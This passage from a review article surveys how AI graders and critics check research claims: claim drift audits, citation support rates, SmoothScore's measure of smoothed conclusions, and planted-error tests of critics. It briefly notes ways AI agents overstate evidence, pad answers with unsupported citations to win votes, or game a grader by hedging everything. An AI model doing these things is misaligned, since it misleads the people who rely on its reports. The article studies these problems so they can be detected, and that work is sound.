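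Their format also removes hedges and subjective qualifiers. This could reduce the effect of confident wording on AI reviewers, which Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured. But the package then has to record the limits of a conclusion elsewhere, for example in the claim's status or its falsification criteria.

### Completing the ledger before the score

The order of the steps can matter too, because a grader who has already decided that a report is good may look for evidence to justify the score. Du and Chung (2026) try to prevent this in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They studied Station, an environment in which several AI agents pursue their own research directions and share results. They gave the agents the main questions of three published papers but withheld the findings, then measured how many the agents rediscovered.

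The evaluator, a GPT-5.5 agent, first reads the original paper and notes what each finding requires and which similar ideas do not count. It then reads the agents' report and fills in an evidence ledger. For each finding, it must record the strongest exact quotation from the report and its location, or note that there is no direct evidence. It must finish the whole ledger before scoring any finding 0 or 1. A finding scores 1 only if the report states the same proposition, provides evidence specific to it and does not contradict it elsewhere. The evaluator gives its overall assessment last.

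To test this procedure, an author of one of the original papers judged six reports on the 11 findings from that paper, without knowing which system had written each report. The author agreed with the majority of three automated evaluations on 64 of the 66 judgements (97%). Many of the judgements were probably easy, because four of the six reports came from systems that rediscovered few of the findings. The test also covered the whole procedure, so it does not show how much completing the ledger first contributed to the agreement.

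Station's report-writing agent was told to present its strongest findings confidently and without unnecessary hedging. A grader that rewards confident wording might favour such a report. Requiring a quotation for every item on a fixed list should reduce this risk.

The evaluator also has an advantage over most graders because it has the original researchers' findings. One criterion requires controls that rule out simpler explanations, such as the frequency of certain words. People who already understood the result could write that criterion in advance. For a new conclusion, like the one in the memory paper, someone would first have to think of the simpler explanation.

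### Claim drift

Wang and colleagues use a map to follow claims through an entire research project. Their system, XCIENTIST, reviews published work, proposes an idea, runs experiments and writes a report. A database built from about 50,000 computer science papers stores source passages together with methods, limitations and test conditions. At each stage, a written contract specifies what the agent must produce, and a separate validator checks the resulting files. The code must also let the system switch off or replace each component of the proposed method to test it separately.

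The researchers define claim drift as an unresolved mismatch between a claim accepted as supported and its source, code or experiment. In symbols, a claim $c$ has drifted at stage $t$ of a project if

$$c \in \mathcal{C}_t^{\text{acc}} \quad \text{and} \quad r(c, \mathcal{B}_t(c)) = 0 \text{ for at least one required relation } r$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_t^{\text{acc}}$ is the set of accepted claims and $\mathcal{B}_t(c)$ is the evidence attributed to claim $c$. Each relation is one of three kinds and has the value 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails.

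| Relation | What has to correspond | Example of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence to idea | What a source found, and under which conditions, with what the agent attributes to it | A result from restricted conditions becomes the basis for a broad design principle |
| Idea to implementation | The method described with the code that ran | The agent tests a replacement for a model but describes it as an addition |
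| Experiment to claim | The cause, scope and certainty of a conclusion with the completed experiments | The agent credits one component with a gain that only the whole system showed |

An agent can change its plan without drift if it updates its claims to match. In a traffic-forecasting project, XCIENTIST set out to add corrections to an existing model's predictions, but its first version replaced the model and performed worse. Later versions restored the original model. This would have been drift only if the agent had presented the replacement's score as a result for the planned corrections.

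The experiment-to-claim relation covers interpretation, and the memory paper's causal claim would fail it. But to confirm this, an auditor has to know that nobody ran the plain agent with equal computation. Wang and colleagues label a claim as supported if every required relation holds, drifted if at least one fails, and unverifiable if the records aren't enough to tell, since they don't treat a missing file as proof that an experiment never happened. The same faulty conclusion could therefore be labeled drifted in a well-documented project and unverifiable in a badly documented one.

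The audit combines the two unfavourable labels into a claim drift rate:

$$\text{CDR} = \frac{N_{\text{drifted}} + N_{\text{unverifiable}}}{N_{\text{claims}}}$$

One of XCIENTIST's projects, a memory system for AI agents, had 43 claims that relied on earlier research. One did not match its source and the auditor could not verify four, so the rate was (1 + 4) / 43 = 11.6%. For InternAgent-1.5, another AI research system, the rate was (2 + 5) / 8 = 87.5%. With only eight claims, a single changed label moves that rate by 12.5 percentage points.

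The name of the measure is misleading, since a project can have a high drift rate without any confirmed drift. In the memory project from EvoScientist, a third system, the auditor found no mismatches but could not verify eight of nine claims about the code, so the drift rate was 88.9%.

### Fewer gaps in the records

Wang and colleagues compared XCIENTIST with EvoScientist, InternAgent-1.5 and AI-Scientist-v2 on three projects: the memory system, traffic forecasting and neural networks that solve heat equations. XCIENTIST had the lowest drift rate for all three relations in every project. Its rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, compared with 10.0% to 100% for the other systems.

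The table adds up the researchers' counts across the nine comparisons. A claim counts more than once if it requires more than one relation.

| System | Records checked | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) |

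Most of XCIENTIST's advantage came from having fewer unverifiable claims. Its rate of confirmed mismatches was almost the same as EvoScientist's. The result is good evidence that XCIENTIST keeps records an auditor can use, but much weaker evidence that it draws better conclusions. Wang and colleagues say this themselves. They built both the system and the audit, so it is not surprising that XCIENTIST stores the kind of records the audit is designed to check.

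For the experiment-to-claim relation, the auditor confirmed 7 mismatches among 308 records from all four systems. Either these agents rarely overclaimed or the auditor missed some cases, and without planted errors the audit cannot distinguish between the two. Many conclusions may also have been modest enough for the evidence to support them. For example, XCIENTIST's memory system improved a score for agreement with reference answers from 0.306 to 0.391 while using 64.2% fewer tokens per query. Extra text cannot explain this gain, although it could explain the one in the constructed memory paper. But the researchers had no tests for some of the system's components, so the result supports a claim about the whole system better than one about any single part.

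### What more evidence changed

An unverifiable claim may still be sound, so Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra web access and had it look for more evidence and reassess all 198 unverifiable records. For the three comparison systems, it found support for 113 of 172 records (about two thirds), classified 34 as drifted and could not resolve 25. For XCIENTIST, it found support for 22 of 26, classified one as drifted and could not resolve three.

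The original rates therefore exaggerated the faults of the comparison systems, but they also missed some real mismatches because those systems' records were incomplete. Adding the newly confirmed cases to the earlier ones gives confirmed drift in 4 of 362 records for XCIENTIST (1.1%), 9 of 111 for EvoScientist (8.1%), 16 of 111 for InternAgent-1.5 (14.4%) and 23 of 122 for AI-Scientist-v2 (18.9%). XCIENTIST does have the lowest rate on these figures. The totals are rough, because the second review did not revisit claims the first had labelled as supported or drifted, and its labels also came from a language model.

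Human reviewers then examined 20 selected records, kept the automated label for 14 of them (70%), and changed the other six to "supported". Five of the six had been labelled unverifiable, and the reviewers changed them after recovering missing run records or results. The sixth had been labelled drifted, and they changed it after clarifying what the claim attributed to its source. The reviewers could consult evidence that the automated audit had not seen, so the 70% agreement is not a simple measure of the auditor's accuracy. The sample is also too small and selective to correct the overall rates.

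The comparison is also uncertain because the four systems made different claims, and XCIENTIST made about three times as many that the audit could assess. Claims from the same project are not independent, so 362 records are much less informative than 362 separate projects would be. The researchers also did not remove parts of XCIENTIST to test whether the database, the component records or the contracts were responsible for its lower rates.

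### Finding the evidence

A map made by a language model can go wrong at any of the five steps, and researchers have measured errors at several of them separately. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced CLAIM-BENCH, which tests whether models can find the claims in a full paper and the evidence for each one. Researchers with publishing experience annotated the claims and evidence in 100 AI papers from 2024. The study then prompted six models to identify the same passages, either all at once, in three stages or one claim at a time.

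The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that the model finds). A perfect score is 1. Each model's best score was between 0.48 and 0.59 for claims and between 0.35 and 0.47 for evidence. The models tended to attach too much evidence. GPT-4-Turbo found 69% of the passages that the annotators had marked, but only 34% of the passages it selected had been marked.

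These models are now old, and people also found the task difficult. When a different group re-annotated 30 of the papers, the average F1 score between annotators was 0.755 for claims, 0.659 for evidence and 0.617 for the links between them. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be cases where reasonable people would disagree about which passages count as evidence.

Newer models seem better at extraction. In *DEER*, GPT-5-mini extracted 90.7% of the claims that experts had identified, although another model judged whether claims matched in meaning, which is more lenient than matching passages. GPT-5-mini was less reliable at classification, with an F1 score of 0.68 for the six types and 0.79 for the simpler question of whether a claim was verifiable. Mistakes on that question matter because a claim wrongly placed in types D to F never reaches the source check. The configuration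 that Han and colleagues chose for that check had an F1 score of 0.87.

Finding the right source is also easier than recording correctly what it shows. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested five models on papers about dangerous infectious diseases. Average F1 scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.80 for recognising that a paper contained a certain kind of data, and from 0.61 to 0.67 for extracting the details. A paper may report the same quantity separately for different age groups or places, so a model can copy a number correctly but attach it to the wrong population. The evaluation did not grade the written reports that interpret these data, partly because grading them would require reference reports based on exactly the same data.

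### Judging the relation

Chen and colleagues tested the judgement step on 2,335 claims, each with a packet of evidence. The claims came from three public collections that people had labelled: 1,535 about climate, 500 from general fact-checking and 300 about scientific findings. An AI agent saw the claims and evidence without the labels and chose one of the four relations for each. Its accuracy varied widely by relation, but overall it was correct for 67.6% of the claims, compared with 38.5% for a baseline that called every claim supported.

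| Correct relation | Claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 900 | 0.786 | 0.672 | 0.725 |
| Contradicts | 622 | 0.778 | 0.807 | 0.792 |
| Missing evidence | 621 | 0.530 | 0.689 | 0.599 |
| Mixed evidence | 192 | 0.389 | 0.229 | 0.289 |

The agent was best at recognising contradictions, where the conflict is usually visible in the evidence. Only about half of its "missing" labels were correct, and "missing" is the right label for the memory paper's causal claim. The agent identified only 44 of the 192 cases of mixed evidence. Recognising these cases is important for detecting smoothing, in which a synthesis of many sources reports mixed or conditional evidence as a decisive conclusion.

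Accuracy was also much higher for scientific findings (85.3%) and general fact-checks (84.4%) than for climate claims (58.7%). The scientific claims came with cited abstracts, whereas broad climate claims often required the agent to combine several pieces of evidence. Judging a paper's main conclusion often requires this kind of synthesis too, so the agent may be less accurate there than it was on the scientific claims. The collections are public, so the underlying model may have seen some of the answers in training.

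The test was also not designed to find undercutting objections. The agent had to decide whether a packet of evidence established a claim, but it did not have to look for other explanations of the experiment's results. For the memory paper, the agent might recognise that the logs contain no mention of planning and still accept that the module caused the higher score.

The agent did better as a filter. It flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that needed attention (88.5%), including those it gave the wrong label. It also wrongly flagged 295 of the 900 supported claims (32.8%). About one flag in five was a false alarm in this test, because most of the claims had a real problem. If only 10 of a paper's 100 claims were faulty, the same error rates would produce about 9 correct flags and 30 false alarms.

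## Can every claim be cited and the conclusion still be wrong?

A claim-evidence map can list a real source for every claim while the main conclusion still lacks support. Kosmos, an AI research system from Edison Scientific, can be used to test this directly because its reports cite something for every statement. Experts checked a sample of these statements and accepted most of the facts and numbers, but far fewer of the interpretations.

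### Kosmos and its 102 statements

*Kosmos* (2025), by Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, describes a system of the same name that starts with a dataset and a research goal from a scientist. For up to 12 hours, Kosmos runs many copies of two agents, one that analyses data and one that searches published work, and collects their results in a shared record. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Each statement in the final reports links to a paper or to the code notebook behind the result.

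The researchers took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and sorted them by type. Expert scientists then marked each statement as supported or refuted, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos cited for it. They tried to reproduce the data analyses and searched the literature for the factual claims. For interpretations, they judged only whether the statement was a reasonable inference from the results, which they were told to assume were correct.

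The experts accepted 79.4% of the statements overall. The counts in the table match the published percentages and add up to the right total. The last column gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals calculated from those counts.

| Type of statement | Supported | Matching count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64% to 92% |
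| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36% to 77% |

With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could be anywhere from just over a third to more than three quarters. The gap between the interpretations and all the other statements (70 of 83 supported) is still unlikely to be chance, with a p-value of about 0.02 on Fisher's exact test. But that test treats the statements as independent, and these came from just three reports.

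The figure for interpretations may also be too high, because the experts assumed that the underlying results were correct. A sensible inference from a mistaken analysis would therefore count as supported. In one of the refuted data analyses, Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, which made a weak correlation look strong. A link to the notebook helps a reader find such a mistake but doesn't show that the analysis is right.

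### Correct figures, doubtful reading

One of the refuted interpretations came from a study of mice whose brains seemed to be safer from injury when their bodies cooled. Scientists cooled one group by activating certain neurons. A second group received the same activation but stayed in a warm enclosure, and a control group received no activation. Kosmos reported that polyunsaturated fats made up a larger share of one class of membrane fats in the cooled mice (0.310) than in the mice kept warm (0.300). It concluded that the membranes had adapted to the cold by changing their composition, which could help preserve their function.

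The expert accepted the figures but rejected the conclusion. The control group's share was 0.306, between the other two and not significantly different from either, which is hard to reconcile with an adaptation to cold. The difference might also be too small to affect how a membrane works. Both objections use numbers already in the report, so checking those numbers against the notebook would not have revealed the problem.

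The expert accepted another interpretation that Kosmos drew from the same dataset. Betaine and carnosine rose together only in the cooled mice, and Kosmos attributed this to temperature rather than to neuronal activation alone. The warm mice had received the same activation, so the experiment had already ruled out activation alone, the main alternative. Kosmos had data and code behind both interpretations, so a grader can tell them apart only by examining the design of the experiment.

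Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims. They suspect it mistakenly treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable ones. They also know of no reliable automated way to judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important. A typical report has three or four sections with about 25 claims each, so a person checking a whole report has to judge up to about 100 claims.

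### From a working link to real support

Citations to web pages can fail earlier, because the page may not contain the fact that an agent attributes to it. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues asked 14 models to answer 130 research questions with cited reports. They used ordinary software to extract each cited sentence and checked whether the link opened. A judge model then decided whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A citation failed this last check if the page contradicted the facts, did not mention them or left them uncertain.

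| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A grader who only opened the links would give all six models nearly full marks. GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links, but fewer than half of its citations led to pages that supported the facts.

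When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported the claims they were attached to fell from 78.6% to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Almost all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

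Some of these failures may come from the method. If a passage ended with a citation, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have based on that source. The researchers also calibrated the judge on only 50 to 100 manually reviewed judgements. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, and newer models may do better, but the method's problems probably don't explain the whole gap between relevance and support.

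Another audit, DeepTRACE, by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, found a similar gap. According to Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, the audit split answers into separate statements and found that many had no support in the sources listed. It also found that research agents gave one-sided answers to debatable questions. Checking citations one at a time would not detect this one-sidedness, since an answer can cite accurate sources for one side and omit the other.

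### Citations and trust

Weak citations would matter less if readers discounted them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two anonymous AI answers to their own questions. They fitted a model of the form

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ preferred})}{P(B \text{ preferred})} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \beta x$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the general strengths of the two AI systems, $x$ is the normalised difference between the answers in some feature, and $\beta$ measures how strongly that feature goes with winning votes. For the number of citations, $\beta$ was 0.209, so users tended to prefer answers with more of them.

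The researchers then had a language model read the cited pages for about 800 conversations and decide whether each page supported its claim. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so a one-unit difference in $x$ went with an increase in the odds of about 33% and 31%, respectively. Users therefore seem to have given irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones.

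Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are only correlations. Users also preferred longer answers, and an answer with many irrelevant citations might have appealed to them for other reasons. But if a developer trained an agent on votes like these, the agent could earn more reward by adding citations that didn't support its claims.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a randomised experiment on 4,927 people in the United States. Participants read Google's AI answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime, and rated how far they trusted each one. One group saw the answers without references. Another saw the same text with clickable references, which were randomly assigned to be valid or faulty for each question.

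References raised trust on average, and people trusted the answers just as much when some references were broken, invalid or invented. But the faulty version replaced only one reference per answer, and only for seven of the nine questions. For the other two, Google's own references already included invented ones, so both versions were faulty. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people overlook a single bad reference, but weaker evidence that they would trust an answer whose references were all invented.

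Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that showed the level of certainty for different parts of an answer. The highlighting lowered trust even when it marked well-supported statements as well as doubtful ones. Macharla Vasu and colleagues similarly found that AI reviewers preferred confident papers. Both effects give writers an incentive to leave out the limits of their evidence.

Both studies involved members of the public using search tools, and neither tested an AI grader. An expert who spends days on a paper may well open the references. But an expert or an AI could still confirm that every citation is accurate and accept a conclusion that goes beyond what the cited sources support.

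### How SmoothScore works

Singha Roy and colleagues developed SmoothScore to detect this last problem in reports that combine many sources. They call a claim smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but the whole claim is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. Their procedure has five steps.

1. A language model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight of them, in the report's own words. It has to keep every hedge and condition, because dropping one would make the claim look stronger than it was.
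2. Two agents read every document that the report cites. The support agent looks for evidence in favour of each claim. The skeptic agent looks for evidence that contradicts or limits the claim, and for successes of rival approaches. It labels evidence for limits that the claim already admits separately, so that the report does not lose marks for being open about them.
3. The model identifies the aspects of each claim that the documents discuss, such as performance, cost or the conditions of a test, and merges duplicates.
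4. It sorts the evidence by aspect, which puts favourable and unfavourable findings on the same point side by side.
5. A judge model compares the claim with the sorted evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means that the claim is materially misleading, and 4 or more means that the smoothing is severe.

If $D$ is the set of documents that the report cites, the evidence for a claim $c$ is

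$$E(c) = \bigcup_{d \in D} \left( S(c,d) \cup R(c,d) \right)$$

where $S(c,d)$ is what the support agent finds in document $d$ and $R(c,d)$ is what the skeptic agent finds there. An ordinary citation check looks only at the source attached to a sentence. SmoothScore can also use a source that the report cites on a different page for a different purpose.

For example, one report said that generating images from discrete tokens appears more promising than building on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It cited a paper on Emu3, a token-based model, in which people preferred Emu3's images to those of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. But in the same paper, Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automatic test. Other cited papers suggest that diffusion, or a combination of the two methods, can also compete. The report cited the Emu3 paper accurately, but its conclusion relies on only the favourable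 part of that paper.

### How common smoothing is

Singha Roy and colleagues scored about 5,700 claims from seven systems on four sets of questions. Four were general models with web search: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5. The other three systems were Google's Gemini Deep Research and two open systems, DR Tulu and QUEST. The table gives each system's lowest and highest rates across the four sets.

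| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.7% to 31.6% | 1.9% to 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% to 27.4% | 1.2% to 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.7% to 54.0% | 2.7% to 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.1% to 59.5% | 5.4% to 9.1% |
| QUEST | 55.2% to 73.0% | 11.6% to 23.0% |
| DR Tulu | 58.8% to 68.5% | 7.1% to 13.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85.0% to 93.4% | 22.5% to 35.4% |

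These rates apply to difficult questions. Reports that mostly require looking up facts leave fewer chances for smoothing. The researchers kept only the open-ended questions that required a lot of synthesis from two of the question sets, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics, which left 35 out of 167. The other two sets, ResearcherBench and the expert-written part of ScholarQA-CS2, already consisted of such questions.

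The choice of judge may also have biased the ranking. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5, and the two systems with the lowest rates also come from OpenAI. Language models sometimes favour text like their own, so a judge from another company would be a useful check. The gap between Luna and Gemini Deep Research is probably too wide for such a bias to explain fully.

Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more. Gemini Deep Research, which cited between 31 and 49 documents per report on average, had the highest smoothing rates. But within each system, reports with more citations had almost the same scores as reports with fewer, so the number of documents is probably not the main cause.

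Language models also overstate the findings of single papers. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a study by Peters and Chin-Yee in which ten models produced about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the texts did, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to overgeneralise.

### Three ways to overstate the evidence

Three patterns recurred across the systems. In *unsupported composition*, a report combines separate findings into a conclusion that nobody tested. One report recommended three techniques for running large models more efficiently and said that using them together "ensures" that response times stay low. The sources showed that each technique can save computation in some settings, but none tested all three together, and each technique can also add overhead.

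*Scope expansion* means presenting a result from particular conditions as a general rule. For example, one report described a family of image-recognition models as needing far fewer parameters and being less prone to overfitting (learning the training examples too closely to do well on new ones). Its sources showed these advantages only in certain comparisons. With little data and no large-scale preliminary training, these models can overfit more.

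*Premature closure* means treating an open problem as solved. A report on training models across several institutions claimed that one method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between their data while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the report's own sources, the method reduces both problems, but it still performs worse as the data differ more, and attacks on privacy remain possible.

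The wording of the question also seems to matter. Smoothing was more pronounced when a user asked which of two approaches was more promising. That question presupposes a winner, and the agents often left out qualifications that complicated their choice. Requests for an overview of a topic had a similar effect, because the agents merged several results into one conclusion or generalised from a single finding.

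### Agreement with human annotators

Two people independently scored 73 of the claims with the judge's rubric, without knowing which system had written each one. They gave the same score for 58% of the claims and came within one point of each other for 96%. The judge gave the same score as the first person for 56% and came within one point for 93%. On this measure, the judge agreed with the first person about as often as the two people agreed with each other.

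The judge was less reliable at deciding whether a claim was materially smoothed. The first annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge had flagged with a score of 3 or more. If the same share of flags were correct in general, Luna's rate of 29% on ResearcherBench would fall to about 18%, before adding any smoothed claims that the judge missed. The annotators did not fully agree with each other on this question (kappa was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the flags the first annotator rejected are debatable rather than wrong. Such errors affect an average over hundreds of claims less than a grade for one report.

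To test whether the extracted evidence was useful, the researchers gave it to Luna and Sonnet 5 and asked them to revise their reports. GPT-5 then graded the revisions against expert-written rubrics unrelated to SmoothScore. Luna's average score rose by 4.4 points from 68.3, and Sonnet 5's by 12.0 from 64.4. Revising without new material added only 0.4 and 1.1 points. Those revisions also made the reports about one and a half times as long, so length alone probably doesn't explain the gains. The extracted evidence worked at least as well as the full documents, with a tenth to a fifth of the text. This suggests that the two agents find material that matters to experts, but the rubrics covered the reports as a whole, not just their conclusions.

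SmoothScore also depends on what a report cites. If the memory paper cited the comparison of web-browsing agents in which a plain agent with more steps beat the best memory module, the skeptic agent could use that finding to question the paper's conclusion. The skeptic agent might find no reason to question it if the paper cited only successful memory systems. An agent that chose one-sided sources, as in the DeepTRACE audit, could therefore get a good score for a conclusion that a wider search would overturn.

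### Giving authors the sources and instructions

One cause of smoothing is that the agents open few of the documents they cite. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Luna worked mostly from search previews with a median length of 585 characters. A preview may contain a paper's main result but none of its limitations.

Singha Roy and colleagues therefore asked both models to write new reports on 61 of the questions under different conditions. In some, the model had the full text of the documents its first report had cited, with web search turned off. In others, it was told to match the strength of its claims to the evidence. The table gives the share of claims that scored 3 or more.

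| What the model had | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| Web search and calibration instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Full documents and calibration instructions | 12.1% | 25.1% |

Together, the two changes removed more than half of the material smoothing, and neither alone achieved half of that reduction. This makes sense because a model can't report a limitation it wasn't given, and it may still leave out one it was given. With both changes, the reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals, so the improvement didn't come from writing less, although they contained about 10% fewer main conclusions.

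This experiment changed how the agents wrote their reports but not what a grader paid attention to, so it doesn't show whether a grader who saw the same evidence would mark a smoothed report down. The measured improvement also comes from SmoothScore's own judge, which scores the quality the agents were told to produce. Human ratings of the new reports would be stronger evidence.

An agent can also avoid smoothing by making weaker claims. One original report, on how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, called for "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen" protection of earlier knowledge. The judge gave this a 4 because the sources included effective methods that do freeze parts of a model. The new version recommended protecting earlier knowledge and listed both frozen and soft methods as options, and it scored 1. It is more accurate, but it no longer recommends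 a particular method. SmoothScore penalises only claims that are too strong, so an agent could do well on it by listing every option and never choosing one.

In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) proposes pairing each claim with a "non-claim", a stronger statement that the evidence does not establish, to limit the conclusion without making it vague. For the memory paper, the claim could be that adding the module raised the benchmark score by 3.0 points, and the non-claim that the module improves planning. Li has not tested whether this framework improves conclusions, but a non-claim would give a grader a definite statement to compare with the paper's title and abstract.

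## Can a separate critic find faulty conclusions?

One way to catch overstated conclusions when grading a paper is to use a separate critic whose only task is to find faults. Researchers usually test critics by planting known errors in papers and counting how many the critic reports. The best systems now find most planted errors in numbers and formulas. Critics have found a smaller share of reasoning errors, but those tests used weaker models. Few of the tests include a case like the memory paper, where every number is accurate but the evidence does not settle the conclusion.

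### What the critic sees

A critic can read the whole paper or only a plain list of its claims and results. The whole paper contains every detail the critic might need, but also many other things to criticise, such as the appendix material that occupied the models in Ghosh and colleagues' study. A critic that reads only the list has fewer distractions and doesn't see the confident wording that raises AI reviewers' scores.

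However, the short list can omit information the critic needs. In the memory paper, only the method section states that the module makes the model process more text. A critic that saw only the two scores and the conclusion would have no particular reason to suspect extra computation. A reasonable compromise is to give the critic each main conclusion, the results behind it and a full description of the experiments.

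A critic that works from extracts can miss errors that a reading of the whole paper would catch. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, describe Skepthical, a system that runs four modules in parallel. One reads the whole paper for general problems, while the others extract and check mathematical statements, numbers and citations. The researchers used a language model to identify which modules had reported each error that Skepthical detected in astrophysics papers. The mathematics module had reported only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors detected, and most of the others came from the module that read the whole paper. The number module reported 27 of 36 numerical errors, and the citation module reported 11 of 21 citation errors. The number and citation modules missed errors mainly because they had never selected the faulty statement for checking.

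*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) describes an agent that reviews a paper by reading it one piece at a time, though it has access to the whole text. The agent keeps a log of claims, questions and notes, which it uses to decide what to read next. It marks each claim as to be verified, supported, weak or invalid. For example, it might record a claim of "robustness across domains" from the introduction, then mark it as weak on finding that the experiments cover only one domain. Every strength or weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log, and the software rejects any point that doesn't.

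### What the critic returns

A usable critique of a conclusion identifies the claim, the evidence offered for it, why that evidence falls short, and what evidence is missing. A grader can then check the objection against the paper instead of trusting the critic. For the memory paper, a critic could raise two objections.

| Part of the critique | Objection to the conclusion | Objection to the finding |
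|---|---|---|
| Claim | Remembering earlier steps caused the rise from 61.0 to 64.0 | The module improves planning |
| Evidence offered | One run with the module and one without it | The overall benchmark score |
| Why the support fails | The module also makes the model process more text, and extra computation could raise the score by itself | The score combines planning with other abilities, such as recalling a fact |
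| Missing evidence | A run of the plain agent with the same amount of computation | Separate scores for tasks that depend on planning and tasks that do not |
| What the paper can still say | The agent scored 3.0 points higher with the module | The module raised the overall score |

A general review might instead recommend "stronger baselines and more discussion of limitations". This is fair advice, but an author could follow it by adding another baseline and a paragraph of caveats without changing the causal claim. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study mostly responded to AI reviewers this way.

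The critic must also be free to report no fault. Suppose a second version of the paper includes the missing run, in which the plain agent gets the extra computation and still scores 61.0. The critic should then drop its objection about computation but keep the one about planning. If it repeated both, it would be reacting to the paper's topic rather than its evidence.

### Why use a separate model?

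An author that missed a rival explanation while writing may miss it again while checking. A grader has to weigh faults against merits to settle on a score, and it may drop a serious objection in the process. Giving the search for faults to a separate model also lets researchers measure how well that model finds them.

The idea grew out of work at OpenAI on helping people evaluate AI output. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries, including the models' own. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, but the models also seemed able to recognise some flaws they did not describe. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code. Human contractors inserted bugs into code and described them, which gave the critic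 examples with known answers. CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also invented bugs. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

This method is easier to apply to code than to scientific conclusions. A programmer can often confirm a bug by running the program, but confirming that extra computation explains a result may take a new experiment.

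### Planted faults in reasoning

Fang and colleagues tested ProReviewer on 115 of the papers that Dycke and Gurevych had edited to break a link in the reasoning. Fang and colleagues checked whether any weakness listed in a review identified the altered finding, result or conclusion. This is a more direct test than Dycke and Gurevych's, which looked only for changes in the reviews.

Three of the systems prompt Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, to write reviews. The other four use Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on the same collection of papers and reviews. The table gives the share of planted errors that each system reported.

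| System | Findings | Results | Conclusions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Scientist-v2 (prompted) | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview (prompted) | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| AgentReview (prompted) | 10% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| ProReviewer (trained) | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| ReviewRL (trained) | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepReview (trained) | 3% | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| CycleReviewer (trained) | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |

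The prompted systems did worst on findings, where the edits are most like ordinary overclaiming, and ProReviewer had its largest lead there. By a rough calculation that treats the systems' reviews as independent, ProReviewer's six-point overall lead over AI-Scientist-v2 falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, but its lead of 14 or 15 points on findings passes it.

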